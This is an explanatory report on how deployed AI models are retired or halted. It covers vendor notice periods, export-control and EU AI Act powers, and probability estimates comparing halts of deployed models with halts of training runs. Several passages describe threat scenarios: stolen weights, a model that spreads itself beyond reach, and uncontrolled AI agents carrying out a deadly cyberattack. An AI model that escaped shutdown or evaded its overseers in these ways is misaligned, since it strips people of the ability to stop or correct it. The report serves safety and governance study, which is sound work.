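OpenAI chose to keep GPT-4o in ChatGPT for about six more months after users who were attached to it protested. These users could cancel their subscriptions but could not keep the model running themselves. By February, far fewer users were protesting and OpenAI had more to offer in the model's place, so the protests had less effect.

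In an emergency, users' attachment to a model would probably do little to slow its shutdown, because they would learn of it too late. They would demand the model's return afterwards, as GPT-4o users did in August 2025. A developer that had withdrawn a popular model as dangerous might have to resist that pressure for months, perhaps without being able to publish its evidence. GPT-4o is an imperfect comparison, because OpenAI presented the retirement as a product decision. Users who were told that a model was dangerous might protest less, or they might not believe the claim.

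### What takes the time?

Suppose an insurer sorts claims with GPT-4o and has "pinned" the August 2024 version, so its software uses only that version. This keeps the model's behaviour from changing unexpectedly. Before switching to a new model, the insurer's staff have to run old claims through it, compare the decisions and rewrite any instructions that no longer work. OpenAI advises customers to compare the answers, speed and cost of both models first. If the insurer is regulated, its compliance department may also have to approve the change.

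A new model can be better overall but still a bad replacement for a particular customer. One developer on OpenAI's forum worried that losing an image model would "break the visual identity" of a game. Another asked OpenAI to keep GPT-4.1 until a replacement behaved like it.

ChatGPT users have no software to update when a model is retired. When OpenAI removed GPT-5.2 from ChatGPT, existing conversations continued automatically on GPT-5.5. This helps to explain why OpenAI gives shorter notice in ChatGPT than in its API. The Decoder reported that OpenAI gave 30 days' notice in ChatGPT for GPT-4.5 and 90 days' for o3. Microsoft planned to upgrade standard GPT-4o deployments automatically from 9 March 2026, three weeks before their retirement. AWS customers have to switch models themselves.

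Fine-tuned versions are harder to replace. A customer makes one by training a model further on its own examples, such as the insurer's past claims. That training doesn't carry over to another model, so the customer has to repeat it on the replacement. OpenAI will retire its fine-tuned GPT-4o models on 14 January 2027, along with the original. Its self-serve fine-tuning service stops accepting new jobs from existing customers on 6 January, so the insurer would have to train a replacement before then or find another supplier.

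On Bedrock, customers can keep using their existing customised versions of a model while the original is in the Legacy stage, but they can't start new fine-tuning jobs on it. In 2025, Microsoft had a separate retirement schedule for fine-tuned models. An emergency halt would also need to cover fine-tuned versions, since each has its own name and probably keeps most of the original's abilities.

Some customers have also paid in advance or reserved computers. Bedrock customers can buy guaranteed capacity for a model, called Provisioned Throughput, and can keep using their existing capacity during the Legacy stage. A model can also stay available to some customers after its official end date. OpenAI invites developers who want continued access to ask its sales team about dedicated capacity, and AWS makes an exception for customers who have a private arrangement with the model's developer. Anyone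 ordering a halt would have to ask about such arrangements, because they don't appear in the public lists.

Finally, a customer may need a replacement that runs in a particular country because its data has to stay there. This may be why AWS ended Claude 3 Haiku on 10 September 2026 in Frankfurt, Tokyo and Northern Virginia but not until November in Singapore, Zurich and Canada, although AWS gives no reason. Customers with strict rules don't always get more time, since AWS also ended the model for government agencies on GovCloud on 10 September.

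OpenAI lets companies and universities turn on selected older models for a limited period if their work depends on them (*Legacy Model Access for Enterprise and Edu Users*). Their administrators have to coordinate many people, so switching takes them longer than it takes an individual subscriber, who can adapt in an afternoon.

### What doesn't take the time?

Refusing a request requires none of this work. When a model reaches its end date, Anthropic's API starts returning a "not found" error. Willison's program received the same kind of error when Anthropic cut off Fable 5 in June, so the company may well have used its routine retirement mechanism in the emergency.

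The notice periods themselves point the same way. Sonnet 4.5's customers got 61 days at Anthropic and 182 days on Bedrock. If notice measured how hard it is to stop a model, AWS would need three times as long as Anthropic to stop the same one:

182 days ÷ 61 days ≈ 3

Anthropic also seems to choose its notice periods by policy. It gave customers 189 days' notice for Claude Opus 3, but its six latest rounds of retirements, from December 2025 to November 2026, all came with 60 to 62 days, in line with its stated minimum. The notice is now about a third as long, but newer Claude models are presumably not three times easier to stop.

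Companies also change retirement dates, sometimes at the last minute. On 1 May 2026, the day Copilot was due to drop Claude Sonnet 4, GitHub postponed the change to 6 May. Google Cloud changed the retirement dates of three Gemini 2.5 models in April, according to its *Vertex AI release notes*, and revised the dates of some Gemini models again in September. If a company can postpone a shutdown on the day, the date probably depends more on its customers' needs than on how quickly its engineers can withdraw the model.

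Some policies allow faster withdrawal. OpenAI's minimum periods apply unless "safety or compliance concerns require a faster timeline", and AWS applies the same exception to GPT-6.1 Sol on Bedrock. Microsoft reserves the right to an "emergency retirement" if it finds a security or compliance problem. In August 2026, OpenAI's *Deprecations* promised as much notice as reasonably possible in such cases, but OpenAI had removed that sentence by November.

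Anthropic and AWS both withdrew Fable 5 in June, three days after launch. They did so even though the promise on Anthropic's retirement page has no emergency exception and AWS promises models of that generation at least 12 months on Bedrock.

Notice periods roughly indicate how long customers need to find, test and approve a replacement, and how long a company is prepared to wait for them. A halt without notice would give customers no time to do this. The insurer would have to process claims by hand or use a model it hadn't tested, and would probably ask for an exemption. A long notice period is therefore a sign that a sudden halt would meet resistance, but it is little evidence of how quickly the host could carry one out.

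We also can't learn much from planned retirements about hosts that don't want to stop serving a model. In every case here, the company that stopped had itself chosen to. The long gap between Anthropic's end date and AWS's gives some idea of what happens when a host sees a good commercial reason to continue, but AWS was free to continue and Anthropic wasn't trying to stop it.

### Retired models still exist

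Retirement seldom means the weights are deleted. Anthropic defines a retired model as one that is no longer available for use, and OpenAI defines a shutdown as the point when its standard API stops accepting requests. Neither definition requires deletion. AWS's newer policy is to remove the model from all its regions, but this could mean removing it from the service while keeping the file. Some retired models also stay in use under the private arrangements.

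Anthropic has committed to preserving its models' weights long term. The commitment covers publicly released models, according to endoflife.date, a website that tracks when software support ends. Anthropic hopes to make past models available again at some point. It is concerned that retirement takes away models users value, prevents researchers from running comparisons with them, and creates risks for safety and for the models' welfare.

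Keeping the weights after an emergency halt lets investigators study what went wrong. It also lets the developer restore the model if the alarm was false or the safeguards improve, as Anthropic did with Fable 5. OpenAI could bring back GPT-4o in August 2025 only because it still had the weights.

But a developer that keeps the file has to keep protecting it. A thief could steal a retired model as easily as a current one, perhaps more easily if security staff pay less attention to old files. New managers or a new owner could also decide to put the model back into service. It is unclear whether Anthropic's commitment to preserve models would cover one it had withdrawn as too dangerous to run. If it did, the company might face calls to delete a model it had promised to keep.

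Some users want companies to make retired models public. Before OpenAI shut down its video generator, Sora 2, in the API on 24 September 2026, someone started a thread on the company's forum asking it to release the weights. Doing so would have kept Sora 2 available, but OpenAI could not have withdrawn it afterwards.

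## Who can legally order every host to stop?

No government appears to have a law that lets it order every host of a model to stop. Each existing power applies to one kind of party, usually the developer or the company that offers the service, and is hard to enforce abroad. Even the American order of June 2026 bound only Anthropic, and AWS withdrew Claude Fable 5 because Anthropic asked it to.

*The Law of Stop* (Perez, 2026) surveyed forty AI laws, standards and company policies and found only seven with a binding requirement to stop a system or service. None of the seven covers the servers, chips or power supply, so none would let an official order the landlord of an AI data center to switch off the machines. But the survey leaves out general laws that governments can use on AI, such as export control, the basis of the June order, so governments can do more than the count suggests.

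### The letter to Anthropic

In the June letter, US commerce secretary Howard Lutnick told Anthropic that it needed a license to export, re-export or transfer Fable 5 or Mythos 5 to any "foreign person" anywhere. According to a Bloomberg report in News Times, *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), he threatened criminal and civil penalties and did not explain why the restriction was necessary.

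Lawyers call this an "is informed" letter. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) can use one to tell a company privately that it now needs a license, without the public consultation usual for a new rule. According to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”*, the department has often used such letters to stop sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to particular Chinese customers, but it had never sent one this broad.

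Strictly speaking, the letter did not order a halt. American customers and permanent residents could lawfully have kept using both models. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* explains that the export rules don't count permanent residents as foreign persons. Anthropic withdrew the models from everyone because it couldn't tell which users were foreign persons.

Perez describes the directive as unpublished and its legal basis as unstated, but Bloomberg had published the letter on 16 June. The letter cites two provisions, and neither fits well. One covers exports that might help the military intelligence services of certain countries, including China, Russia and Venezuela, but the letter covered foreigners from every country. The other allows interim controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security.

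The second provision also has a process for interagency review and public notice. In *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (Office of Rep. Liccardo, 2026), four House members from both parties asked Lutnick whether he had followed that process. Jeffrey Kessler, who runs BIS, told a House committee in July that there had been no interagency review and that none was required, according to S&P Global (2026).

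### Is answering a prompt an export?

*A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) separates three things the government might have been trying to control: the weights, dangerous answers and access to the running model. The weights fit export law best because they are the technology itself. But they stay on the servers when someone uses Claude, so controlling them would mainly affect Anthropic's foreign employees, including some of the researchers needed to fix the problem.

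An answer might count as controlled technology if it contained information needed to build something the export rules already cover, such as tools for cyberattacks. But the letter named the two models and did not mention particular answers.

That leaves access, where the government's case looks weakest. The rules treat the "release" of technology to a foreigner inside the United States as an export to that person's home country. BIS has traditionally applied this to handing over something like source code, and someone who chats with Fable 5 never sees its weights or code. BIS also explained in 2016 that potential access is not a release, and it has classified cloud computing as a service outside the rules.

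The government could reply that access lets foreign laboratories distil a model from its answers, as Anthropic itself has complained. Harvard Law Review compares those answers to object code, the form of a program that a computer runs. The rules on release exclude object code, even though a skilled engineer can sometimes reconstruct the source code from it. If that possibility doesn't make sharing object code a release, it is hard to see why the possibility of distillation should make a conversation with a model a release. Congress also seems to have doubted that existing law was enough. In January 2026 the House passed the Remote Access Security Act, a bill to extend export controls to foreigners' remote use of controlled American technology.

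No court has ruled on whether such an order is lawful. Legion LegalTech, an Anthropic customer, sued on 23 June to have a federal judge in Washington cancel the order, according to The Next Web (2026). It argued, among other things, that the government had exceeded its powers under the Export Control Reform Act, according to MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US to undo Fable 5, Mythos 5* (2026). It dropped the case once access returned, as Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360* confirms. The next developer to receive such a letter will therefore have to decide whether to obey without knowing whether it is lawful, and the threat of criminal charges is a strong reason to comply before challenging it.

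### Hosts abroad and published weights

The regulation that Lutnick cited also lets BIS announce a license requirement in the Federal Register, the government's official journal, instead of writing to companies one at a time. A published notice could cover AWS, Google, the neoclouds and every other inference host subject to American export law. This is probably the closest thing the United States has to an order to every host, although it would face the same doubts about whether access is an export.

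A foreign host with its own copy of the weights is harder to stop by legal order. US export rules can still apply to American software abroad, which is why the letter mentions re-exports. But BIS's *Encryption items NOT Subject to the EAR*, guidance written for a different kind of software, explains that the rules impose no duties unless someone exports, re-exports or transfers the item. A host in Switzerland that already has the file isn't moving it, so it would need a license to answer its customers only if an answer counts as a transfer.

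The rules don't cover most published weights. eCFR's *§ 734.7 Published* exempts unclassified software that is available to the public without restrictions on redistribution. The Linux Foundation relies on this exemption for open-source software. BIS therefore couldn't use a letter like June's to recall OpenAI's published open-weight models, even from hosts in the United States.

The exemption might even have helped Anthropic, because one listed way to publish software is through a subscription open to anyone. If using Fable 5 counts as receiving the software, Anthropic had arguably published it already by selling subscriptions, and if it doesn't, Anthropic had exported nothing. The government might answer that a subscription with conditions of use isn't unrestricted.

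### Withdrawal from the European market

European law names withdrawal directly. Under Article 93 of the EU's AI Act, the European Commission may request the provider of a general-purpose model, such as Claude, to restrict its availability, withdraw it or recall it. The Commission has been able to enforce this since 2 August 2026. "Request" sounds mild, but a provider that refuses risks a fine of 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with a turnover of €20 billion, the maximum would be:

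€20 billion × 3% = €600 million

The Commission would need evidence before it used this power. A scientific panel of independent experts can alert it to a model that seems to pose a concrete risk at EU level. The AI Office, which supervises these models for the Commission, may then evaluate the model, and the Commission may demand access to it. The panel can't compel access itself or make anyone act on its alert. This process could take weeks or months, so Article 93 is better suited to keeping a model off the market than to stopping one overnight.

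Providers that have signed the EU's voluntary code of practice have promised to withdraw a model themselves if its systemic risks are unacceptable. This could be much faster than a legal order, but the provider decides which risks are acceptable.

A request under Article 93 binds the provider, not its hosts. If the Commission asked Anthropic to withdraw Fable 5, Anthropic would have to pass the instruction to AWS, as it did in June. It is also unclear what recalling a model means when another company has a copy. The Act defines recall to include disabling an AI system that customers already have, but that definition was written for systems (products built with a model), not for models.

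National regulators in the EU can give a company up to 15 working days to correct, withdraw or recall an individual AI system that breaks the rules and presents a risk. If the company does too little, the regulator can ban the system from its national market. The other EU countries must follow if the ban is found to be justified.

### Laws aimed at the service

The table compares the main halting powers in Perez's survey. It follows the text of each law as he reprints it, using unofficial translations for China and Vietnam.

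| Law | Who can order a stop | Who has to act | When |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 93 | European Commission | The model's provider | At the Commission's discretion |
| EU AI Act, Article 79 | National regulators | The system's operator | The system breaks the rules and presents a risk |
| China's generative AI measures (2023) | Several regulators | The service provider | The provider refuses to correct a violation, or the circumstances are serious |
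| China's measures on human-like AI (2026) | Several regulators | The service provider | As above; the provider must also act on major security threats it finds |
| Korea's Framework Act on Intelligent Informatization | The head of any central government agency | Developers, service providers and users | Imminent harm to people's lives or bodies |
| Korea's Framework Act on AI (2026) | The science minister | AI businesses | An investigation finds a violation |
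| Vietnam's Law on AI | State agencies | Developers and providers | A serious incident or, for older systems, a risk of serious harm |
| California's AI Transparency Act | No official; the provider must revoke the license | The company licensing the system | It removes the system's ability to label its output |

China's powers are mostly about controlling information. A provider that finds illegal content must stop generating and transmitting it, and regulators can suspend the whole service. The text Perez reprints allows suspension after warnings and an order to correct the problem, and also where "the circumstances are serious". Regulators could therefore probably move faster than Perez suggests when he writes that suspension comes only after those steps. Fines for human-like services are at most 200,000 yuan (about $28,000), even when someone's life or health has suffered, so the power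 to suspend the service matters far more.

An order to suspend a service does not affect copies of the weights elsewhere. If Beijing suspended Moonshot's own service, GitHub and Microsoft could keep running Kimi K2.7 Code in the United States. None of the forty instruments applies to the sites where people download models, either.

In September 2026 the United States and China announced a channel for AI incidents. One government could use it to warn the other in such a case, but each would still have to use its own law to order the hosts in its territory to stop.

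Korea's Framework Act on Intelligent Informatization is the only law in the table that lets officials call for an "emergency shutdown". It also covers the widest range of parties, because an agency can send its request to a developer, a service provider or a user. Recipients must comply unless they have good cause not to. However, the science minister may only recommend that companies build a shutdown function, so a company could receive a valid request and have no quick way to carry it out. Because dozens of agencies can send requests, companies might also get conflicting ones. Korea's newer AI act funds research into making emergency shutdown work, six years after the older act introduced the power to request it.

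Vietnam's law requires the developer and provider to fix, suspend or recall a system after a serious incident and to notify the authorities. The authorities can also order a suspension without waiting for the companies to fail to act.

### Orders that reach the customer

Customers can also have a legal duty to stop using a model, even if a host is slow to withdraw it. Greenberg Traurig warned in June that an American company might itself be making an export if its internal tools passed a foreign employee's requests to Fable 5. It advised companies to find these connections, record when they cut each one off, and check whether any supplier was still sending requests to the suspended models.

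Under export control, officials can also restore access customer by customer. When Lutnick let listed organisations use Mythos 5 again in late June, the exemption also covered their foreign employees, according to Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies*.

Once the EU's rules for high-risk systems apply, a customer such as a hospital must suspend its use of a system that it has reason to think is dangerous even when used as instructed. It must also inform the provider and the regulator. The provider must build in a stop button or something similar for the hospital's staff, but no public authority can order anyone to press it, and the hospital cannot make other customers stop using the system.

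### One order in five places

Suppose an American developer has been selling a closed model for a year when officials conclude that it can help attackers shut down power grids. The Commerce Department sends the developer a letter like the one in June. An American cloud company runs the model in Virginia, Frankfurt and a Gulf state. An inference host in Switzerland has its own copy under license, and a European health ministry runs another copy on an air-gapped system.

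In Virginia, the letter binds the developer immediately but covers only foreign users. If the developer can't identify those users, it will probably ask the cloud company to refuse all users. In June, Anthropic's own service stopped less than five hours after the letter arrived.

The cloud company's servers in Frankfurt should stop at about the same time. The letter doesn't name the company, so its duty to stop them comes from its contract with the developer. If the company refused, BIS could send it a letter too. German regulators and the Commission could eventually step in under the AI Act, but probably not that week.

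The same route and timetable apply to the Gulf servers as long as the American company runs them. If a local partner runs them, the developer needs the cooperation of that partner, which may take orders from its own government. Perez's table includes no Gulf state, so it doesn't show whether a regulator there could itself order the halt.

The letter doesn't bind the Swiss host, because Article 93 applies to the provider and the EU market, and Switzerland had no binding AI statute as of July 2026. The developer can ask the host to stop and, if their contract allows it, end the license. The host could stop that afternoon, but if it refused, the developer might have to spend months in court while customers who lost the model in Frankfurt moved their requests to Switzerland.

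The letter probably forbids the developer to send the health ministry any more updates, but it doesn't require the ministry to switch off a copy it already has. For that, the developer has to rely on its contract and on someone at the ministry agreeing to act, so there is no deadline. The ministry might have its own duty under the AI Act to suspend the system, but only if it came to believe the warning.

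If the developer had published the weights, the letter might still stop the developer's own service, but anyone else, including hosts in Virginia, could lawfully keep running the model.

### Speed and discretion

In its June statement, Anthropic accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe deployments through a "statutory process that is transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts". Days earlier, Dario Amodei had called for such a power, based on third-party assessments and with protection against political favoritism.

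Officials defended the letter as a fast response to a serious risk. One told Axios that the model had to stay locked down until the government had strengthened its national security systems, perhaps within weeks (*Trump admin blocks foreign access to Anthropic's most powerful AI*, 2026). That is a reason to act before a public consultation could finish. At the July hearing, Kessler said the decision rested on the department's own evaluation of the risk, and that he did not think more regulation "equates to more national security".

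Officials may need discretion because they may have to stop a model within a day of learning that it is dangerous. But the same discretion lets them single out a company they dislike. Rozenshtein notes that the government reportedly had no plans to restrict other models with similar abilities, and that it was already in a dispute with Anthropic over the Pentagon's blacklisting of the company. The House members asked what Anthropic would have to do to get the order lifted, and who would decide. Without an answer, a developer can't know which fixes would be enough.

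A law could allow both speed and review. Ted Lieu, one of the four members who questioned the June letter, introduced the AI Kill Switch Act with a Republican colleague, Nathaniel Moran, on 23 July. It would let the secretary of homeland security order large developers to restrict or shut down a model after a defined incident. The company would have to obey at once, but could ask for reconsideration within 48 hours, get a decision within five days and then go to court. The bill has gaps, since it applies only after an incident and doesn't cover companies that only supply computing. It had not become law when Perez published his survey in October.

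Giving officials more authority may also help less with agents than with other AI. Perez had two language models classify 1,213 reported AI harms, and settled their disagreements by fixed rules and his own review. Nobody stopped the system in 972 cases. In 632 of these, a stop was possible but something necessary was missing, and in 506 of the 632 it was legal authority rather than technology. Much of the 506 comes from a rule that counted deepfakes and similar content as legal gaps. Among agents, the technology was missing in 30 cases and the authority in only five. But most of those 30 involved vehicles or robots, so they are weak evidence about agents running in a data center.

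For now, American officials can often get what they want without an order. In June, OpenAI delayed the release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request, under protest. A month later, Kessler told Congress that companies now knew BIS had "tools at our disposal" if they did not cooperate. If the next developer withdraws a model after an informal request, a court may have no order to review.

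## How much harder is halting a deployed model than halting a training run?

An order to stop a model works only if every working copy is controlled by someone who obeys it. Barnett (2026) argues in *The Closing Window* that this makes a deployed model much harder to restrain than a training run. A frontier model may take 10,000 or 100,000 GPUs to train, but a few GPUs can run it afterwards. Barnett works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that favours a worldwide halt to frontier AI, and his claim supports MIRI's case for acting before dangerous models exist.

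A training halt succeeds when nobody is updating the model's weights, and a deployment halt succeeds when no replica is answering anyone's requests. We can compare the two on four measures: how many independent parties have to act, how long the slowest takes, how much capacity remains if some don't act, and what the people who depend on the model lose.

### Everyone must stop, or anyone can stop

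Suppose every weight holder has to stop a deployed model, and each independently has a 95% chance of doing so in time. The chance that all of them do is then 0.95 raised to the power of the number of holders.

| Weight holders | Chance that all stop in time |
|---|---|
| 1 | 95% |
| 5 | 77% |
| 20 | 36% |
| 100 | 0.6% |

For a hundred holders to have a 95% chance of all stopping, each would have to be about 99.95% reliable.

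Now suppose that a training run depends on five participants, such as the developer, a cloud company, the owner of the building, the electricity supplier and the firm that maintains the network. If any one of them can stop the run, it continues only if all five fail to act. At 95% each, the chance of that is:

0.05 × 0.05 × 0.05 × 0.05 × 0.05 ≈ 0.0000003, or about one in three million

Even if each participant would act only half the time, the run would stop in 97% of cases.

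Training software can work much the same way. *Scalable Machine Learning Training Infrastructure for Online Ads Recommendation* (2025) describes how Google trains its advertising models. When one job in a run must shut down, for instance for machine maintenance, a controller warns all the others and the job saves its progress before it exits. The controller then blocks the next stage of training until the missing job returns. These aren't language models, though, and the jobs are programs inside one company rather than separate organisations.

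For a deployed model, the calculation should use the number of weight holders, not the number of regions or sellers. Customers could call Claude Fable 5 on Amazon Bedrock from 33 regions, but AWS makes one decision for all of them, so its probability counts once. If 33 separate companies each ran the model in one region, the chance that all of them stopped would be only 18%. AWS can also repeat a command that fails in Tokyo until it works, whereas a company that has refused once may well refuse again. Resellers don't enter the calculation because they have no copy to stop.

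### Where the calculation misleads

Weight holders rarely decide independently. In June 2026, AWS and Google both acted on Anthropic's request, which followed from one government letter. In the extreme case, twenty hosts all follow the same legal advice, so either all of them stop or none does. The chance of a complete halt is then 95%, compared with 36% if they decided independently. On average, one host in twenty still refuses, but a failed halt leaves all twenty running, instead of the one or two that usually remain when hosts decide independently.

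Competition, however, discourages hosts from stopping. When one host stops, its customers look for another, which makes it more profitable for the remaining hosts to continue. The last host to decide may therefore be the least likely to stop.

The training example also makes the generous assumption that all five participants know there is something to stop. The electricity supplier doesn't know what the chips are doing, and the building's owner knows little more. If only the developer can see that a run has become dangerous, only one of the five has reason to stop it, and the chance of a halt falls to 95%, the same as for a deployed model with a single weight holder.

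People who can see a danger may still leave it to someone else to act. Perez describes an accident in February 2026 at a station in Somerville, Massachusetts, where a man fell on an escalator and his shirt caught in the steps. Riders passed him for more than twenty minutes before a transit employee stopped the escalator. Anyone was allowed to press the marked stop button, but nobody had. The man died ten days later. A landlord who suspects something is wrong in a tenant's data center has far more reason to hesitate than those riders did, because cutting the power could bring a lawsuit.

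### The slowest party and the last one percent

A halt takes as long as its slowest host, so the average time hardly matters. If each of twenty independent hosts has a 95% chance of stopping the model within a day, there is a 64% chance that at least one is still running it after a day.

The few real cases don't show that training stops faster. In September 2026, OpenAI stopped one of its own training runs about two and a half hours after a reviewer acknowledged an alert. In June, Anthropic's API began rejecting requests for Fable 5 less than five hours after the government's letter arrived, and AWS acted on Anthropic's request the same evening.

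The OpenAI and Anthropic times both include delays from confusion or argument, so neither shows how long the shutdown mechanism itself takes. But neither suggests that a closed model on cooperative clouds takes much longer to stop than a training run.

The difference is far clearer when a halt is incomplete. Suppose a model has 10,000 replicas and 99% of them stop:

10,000 × 1% = 100 replicas

The service would be too overloaded for ordinary customers to use, but each surviving replica would still be a complete model. According to Perez, about 700 agents took part in the July attack on Hugging Face. If one replica can run ten agents at once, the remaining 100 replicas could run 1,000, more than took part in that attack.

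A training run that loses 99% of its chips is in much worse shape. Suppose it needed 100,000 GPUs for three months. If speed is proportional to the number of chips, the remaining 1,000 GPUs would take 100 times as long:

3 months × 100 = 300 months, or 25 years

The same 1,000 GPUs could serve 125 copies of a finished model, at eight GPUs each. Shutting down most of the GPUs is therefore nearly as good as shutting down all of them when the goal is to halt a training run, but it may be almost useless against a deployed model if a few copies can do serious harm.

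### Four kinds of deployed model

The table applies the measures to four cases, with a training run for comparison.

| Case | Who has to act | How long the slowest may take | What remains if some don't act | Cost to users |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training run | The developer | Hours | A checkpoint, and too few chips to continue quickly | Low, since released models keep working |
| Closed model under one developer | The developer and any cloud with its own copy | Hours | Every replica at the company that refuses | High if there is no good substitute |
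| Closed model with some disconnected installations | The same companies and each independent operator | Weeks or longer | A few servers at each installation | High, since a substitute may be hard to install |
| Open-weight model | Every host and everyone who kept a download | No limit | Anything from a laptop to a data center | Mostly falls on people who comply |
| Unauthorised copies | Whoever has the copy, or the owner of the machine | Until somebody finds them | Perhaps one server, under hostile control | Low for a targeted search, enormous for a blunt one |

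Fable 5 belongs in the row for closed models under one developer, and Anthropic, AWS and Google all had copies to stop. If each company has a 95% chance of stopping its copies, the chance that all three do is 86%. That is lower than for a training run under one developer, but the problem is largely the same kind.

A few disconnected installations change the odds considerably. Suppose three ministries each run their own copy, and that each has only a 70% chance of stopping in time because it distrusts the warning or depends on the model:

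0.95³ × 0.7³ ≈ 29%

The three ministries may have a tiny share of the replicas, but they reduce the chance of a complete halt far more than the clouds do. Technical controls may not help much. Ansari assessed twenty ways of monitoring, verifying or restricting inference and found that major providers already use the technology behind fifteen of them, but rated none as adequate against a highly capable state that runs the model itself.

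A complete halt is not a realistic goal for an open-weight model, because nobody can count the people who hold copies. It is more useful to estimate how much of the model's use would end if the big hosts dropped it. Most of it could end, but the people who lost access would be the ones willing to follow a rule.

A stolen model can be hard to halt even if it has only one unauthorised holder. A thief will almost certainly not stop on request, so someone else has to find the machine and switch it off. If the search fails, only drastic options remain. Barnett cites a report by the research organisation RAND on extreme countermeasures against a model that spreads by itself, including shutting down the global internet or setting off high-altitude electromagnetic pulses to disable electronics. He doubts that even these would be enough, partly because some data centers have shielding.

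### Is it enough to control the chips?

In *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities*, Barnett, Scher and Abecassis (2025) call an emergency shutdown "relatively technically straightforward" while the AI systems remain in data centers. If a system has spread widely across personal computers, they think a shutdown would be much more difficult and are unsure whether it is feasible. In rating the available tools, they see no technological obstacle to controls at the data center level, but say that controls on consumer computers lack even working prototypes.

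"Straightforward" here describes only switching off a building that somebody has already found. In a halt across many companies, working out which building to switch off and persuading its owner could take most of the time.

Barnett thinks the difficulty of halting a deployed model depends mainly on how widely it has spread. If a dangerous model is public and small enough to run on unmonitored machines, he writes, it may be effectively impossible to stop people from using it. He would rather prevent such models from being trained, because restricting them afterwards would mean monitoring even small clusters. In *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, Barnett and Scher (2025) likewise want governments to build an "Off Switch" before they need it, meaning the technical, legal and institutional means to halt both development and deployment.

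Others put more weight on the scarcity of computing power. Kryś and colleagues argue that governments could intervene at the large clusters that open-weight models need to run at scale. *A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling* (2025) similarly argues that when a model uses a lot of computing power for each answer, its users may have to rent that power from cloud companies, which could check who they are.

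*Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (Ord, 2025) argues that open and stolen weights will matter less if developers increasingly improve their models by using more computing on each task after release. Suppose a difficult task takes 1,000 servers a day. Someone with the weights and one server would need 1,000 days, or almost three years, to do the same work. Halting the model on the large clouds would then prevent most of the danger, even though copies of the weights remained.

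The best reply is that some dangerous tasks are cheap. Epoch AI found that an open model could turn Firefox fixes into working attacks for roughly $1,000 each, which a small criminal group could afford. Ord also expects this kind of scaling to reduce the need for high-power data centers. If companies then spread their inference over many smaller sites, anyone enforcing a halt would have more buildings to find.

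Those who favour controlling chips can answer that a partial halt is still worth having. Cutting the replicas from 10,000 to 100 would make a campaign of automated fraud about a hundred times smaller. Barnett partly agrees, accepting that a dangerous use that takes a great deal of computing may be possible only on large clusters that governments would already be monitoring. The disagreement is therefore largely about how much computing a serious harm requires. The case for controlling chips is stronger for harms that grow with the number of agents, while dispersal matters much more for a harm that one agent could cause given enough time, such as helping somebody design a weapon.

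### What a halted run leaves behind

Halting a training run is harder than the comparison so far suggests, because a halted run leaves a checkpoint from which training can resume. *BootSeer* (2025), a study of how large runs start up, reports that engineers routinely return to an earlier checkpoint when a model suddenly gets worse, and that several teams may take one base model and finish its training in different ways.

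Turning a checkpoint into a product can take very little specialised hardware. *Optimizing Effective Training Time for Large-Scale Recommendation Systems* (2026) describes a company's pipeline for models that recommend content. Previously, the training program also prepared the finished model for release, leaving its GPUs idle during that step. Now it saves a checkpoint and exits, and a separate job prepares the model without using GPUs. This cut the training job's shutdown time from more than 25 minutes to 3.3 minutes or less. A large language model usually needs more work before release, but an order that stopped only the training job would still allow a similar second job to run.

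The usefulness of the checkpoint left by a halted training run depends on when the halt comes. A checkpoint from the first week may be of little use, but one from the last week is almost the finished model. The developer can promise not to deploy it, and the halt then depends on that promise and on the security of the file. Barnett adds that ordinary training puts copies of the weights on many different chips, and that nobody knows how to prove to a rival government that every copy is gone. The developer could also extract a hidden copy much more easily than an outsider.

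Training may also become harder to stop. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) warns that if training across scattered machines keeps improving, outsiders could lose the ability to detect frontier runs within a decade. It cites a RAND model in which developers could in theory have disguised the training of BLOOM, a 2022 open language model, as 58 smaller jobs.

Better algorithms have a similar effect. Barnett cites estimates that the computing needed to reach a given level of ability falls by a factor of between 3 and 60 each year. At the slow end of that range, a run that needs 100,000 GPUs today would need about 1,200 in four years:

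100,000 ÷ 3⁴ ≈ 1,200

At the fast end, it would need fewer than 30 in two years. These estimates assume that progress continues at the same rate and that the run takes equally long, and the range is too wide to support a forecast. But if progress continues at anything like these rates, many more organisations will be able to train a model that only a few can train now, and stopping all of them would involve the same difficulties as stopping many weight holders.

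### The delay before anyone decides

Users' dependence on a model could delay a halt longer than the technical work of shutting it down. *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025), which applies a safety-engineering method to AI, describes people who recognise that they should take a system offline but are unwilling to do it. Their company may earn its revenue from the system, a public service may run on it, or powerful investors may object. Managers who have staked their reputations on the project may also find it hard to admit a problem.

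A training halt avoids most of this, because customers can keep using the models they already have. Barnett wants restrictions on development to leave existing, safer models running for that reason. A training halt doesn't avoid all of it, because investors are paying for data centers on the assumption that models will keep improving, and Barnett expects AI companies to lobby against restraint.

*Infinite Potential*, a RAND report (Smith, Boudreaux et al., 2025), gives some evidence of how officials might weigh a shutdown. It describes a two-hour exercise run four times with a total of 50 participants, 17 of them current or former US officials. In the scenario, they advised the president on a cyberattack that had killed 26 people in Los Angeles and turned out to be the work of uncontrolled AI agents. In every run, participants questioned whether the United States could shut down, on a wide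 scale, the robots, vehicles and infrastructure at risk. They noted that the companies that built and operated these systems, some of them foreign, would have to cooperate.

The participants also wanted estimates of how their emergency measures would affect the economy and society before taking them, but none were ready. Their preferred response depended heavily on who was behind the attack. If it was China, they leaned towards confrontation, but if it was a rogue AI, they wanted China's help to lock down networks. An exercise can't show what officials would do with real lives at stake, and this one dealt more with physical systems than with models in the cloud. Still, a government that didn't know who was attacking it or how much harm a shutdown would do could easily lose days before giving an order that engineers could carry out in minutes.

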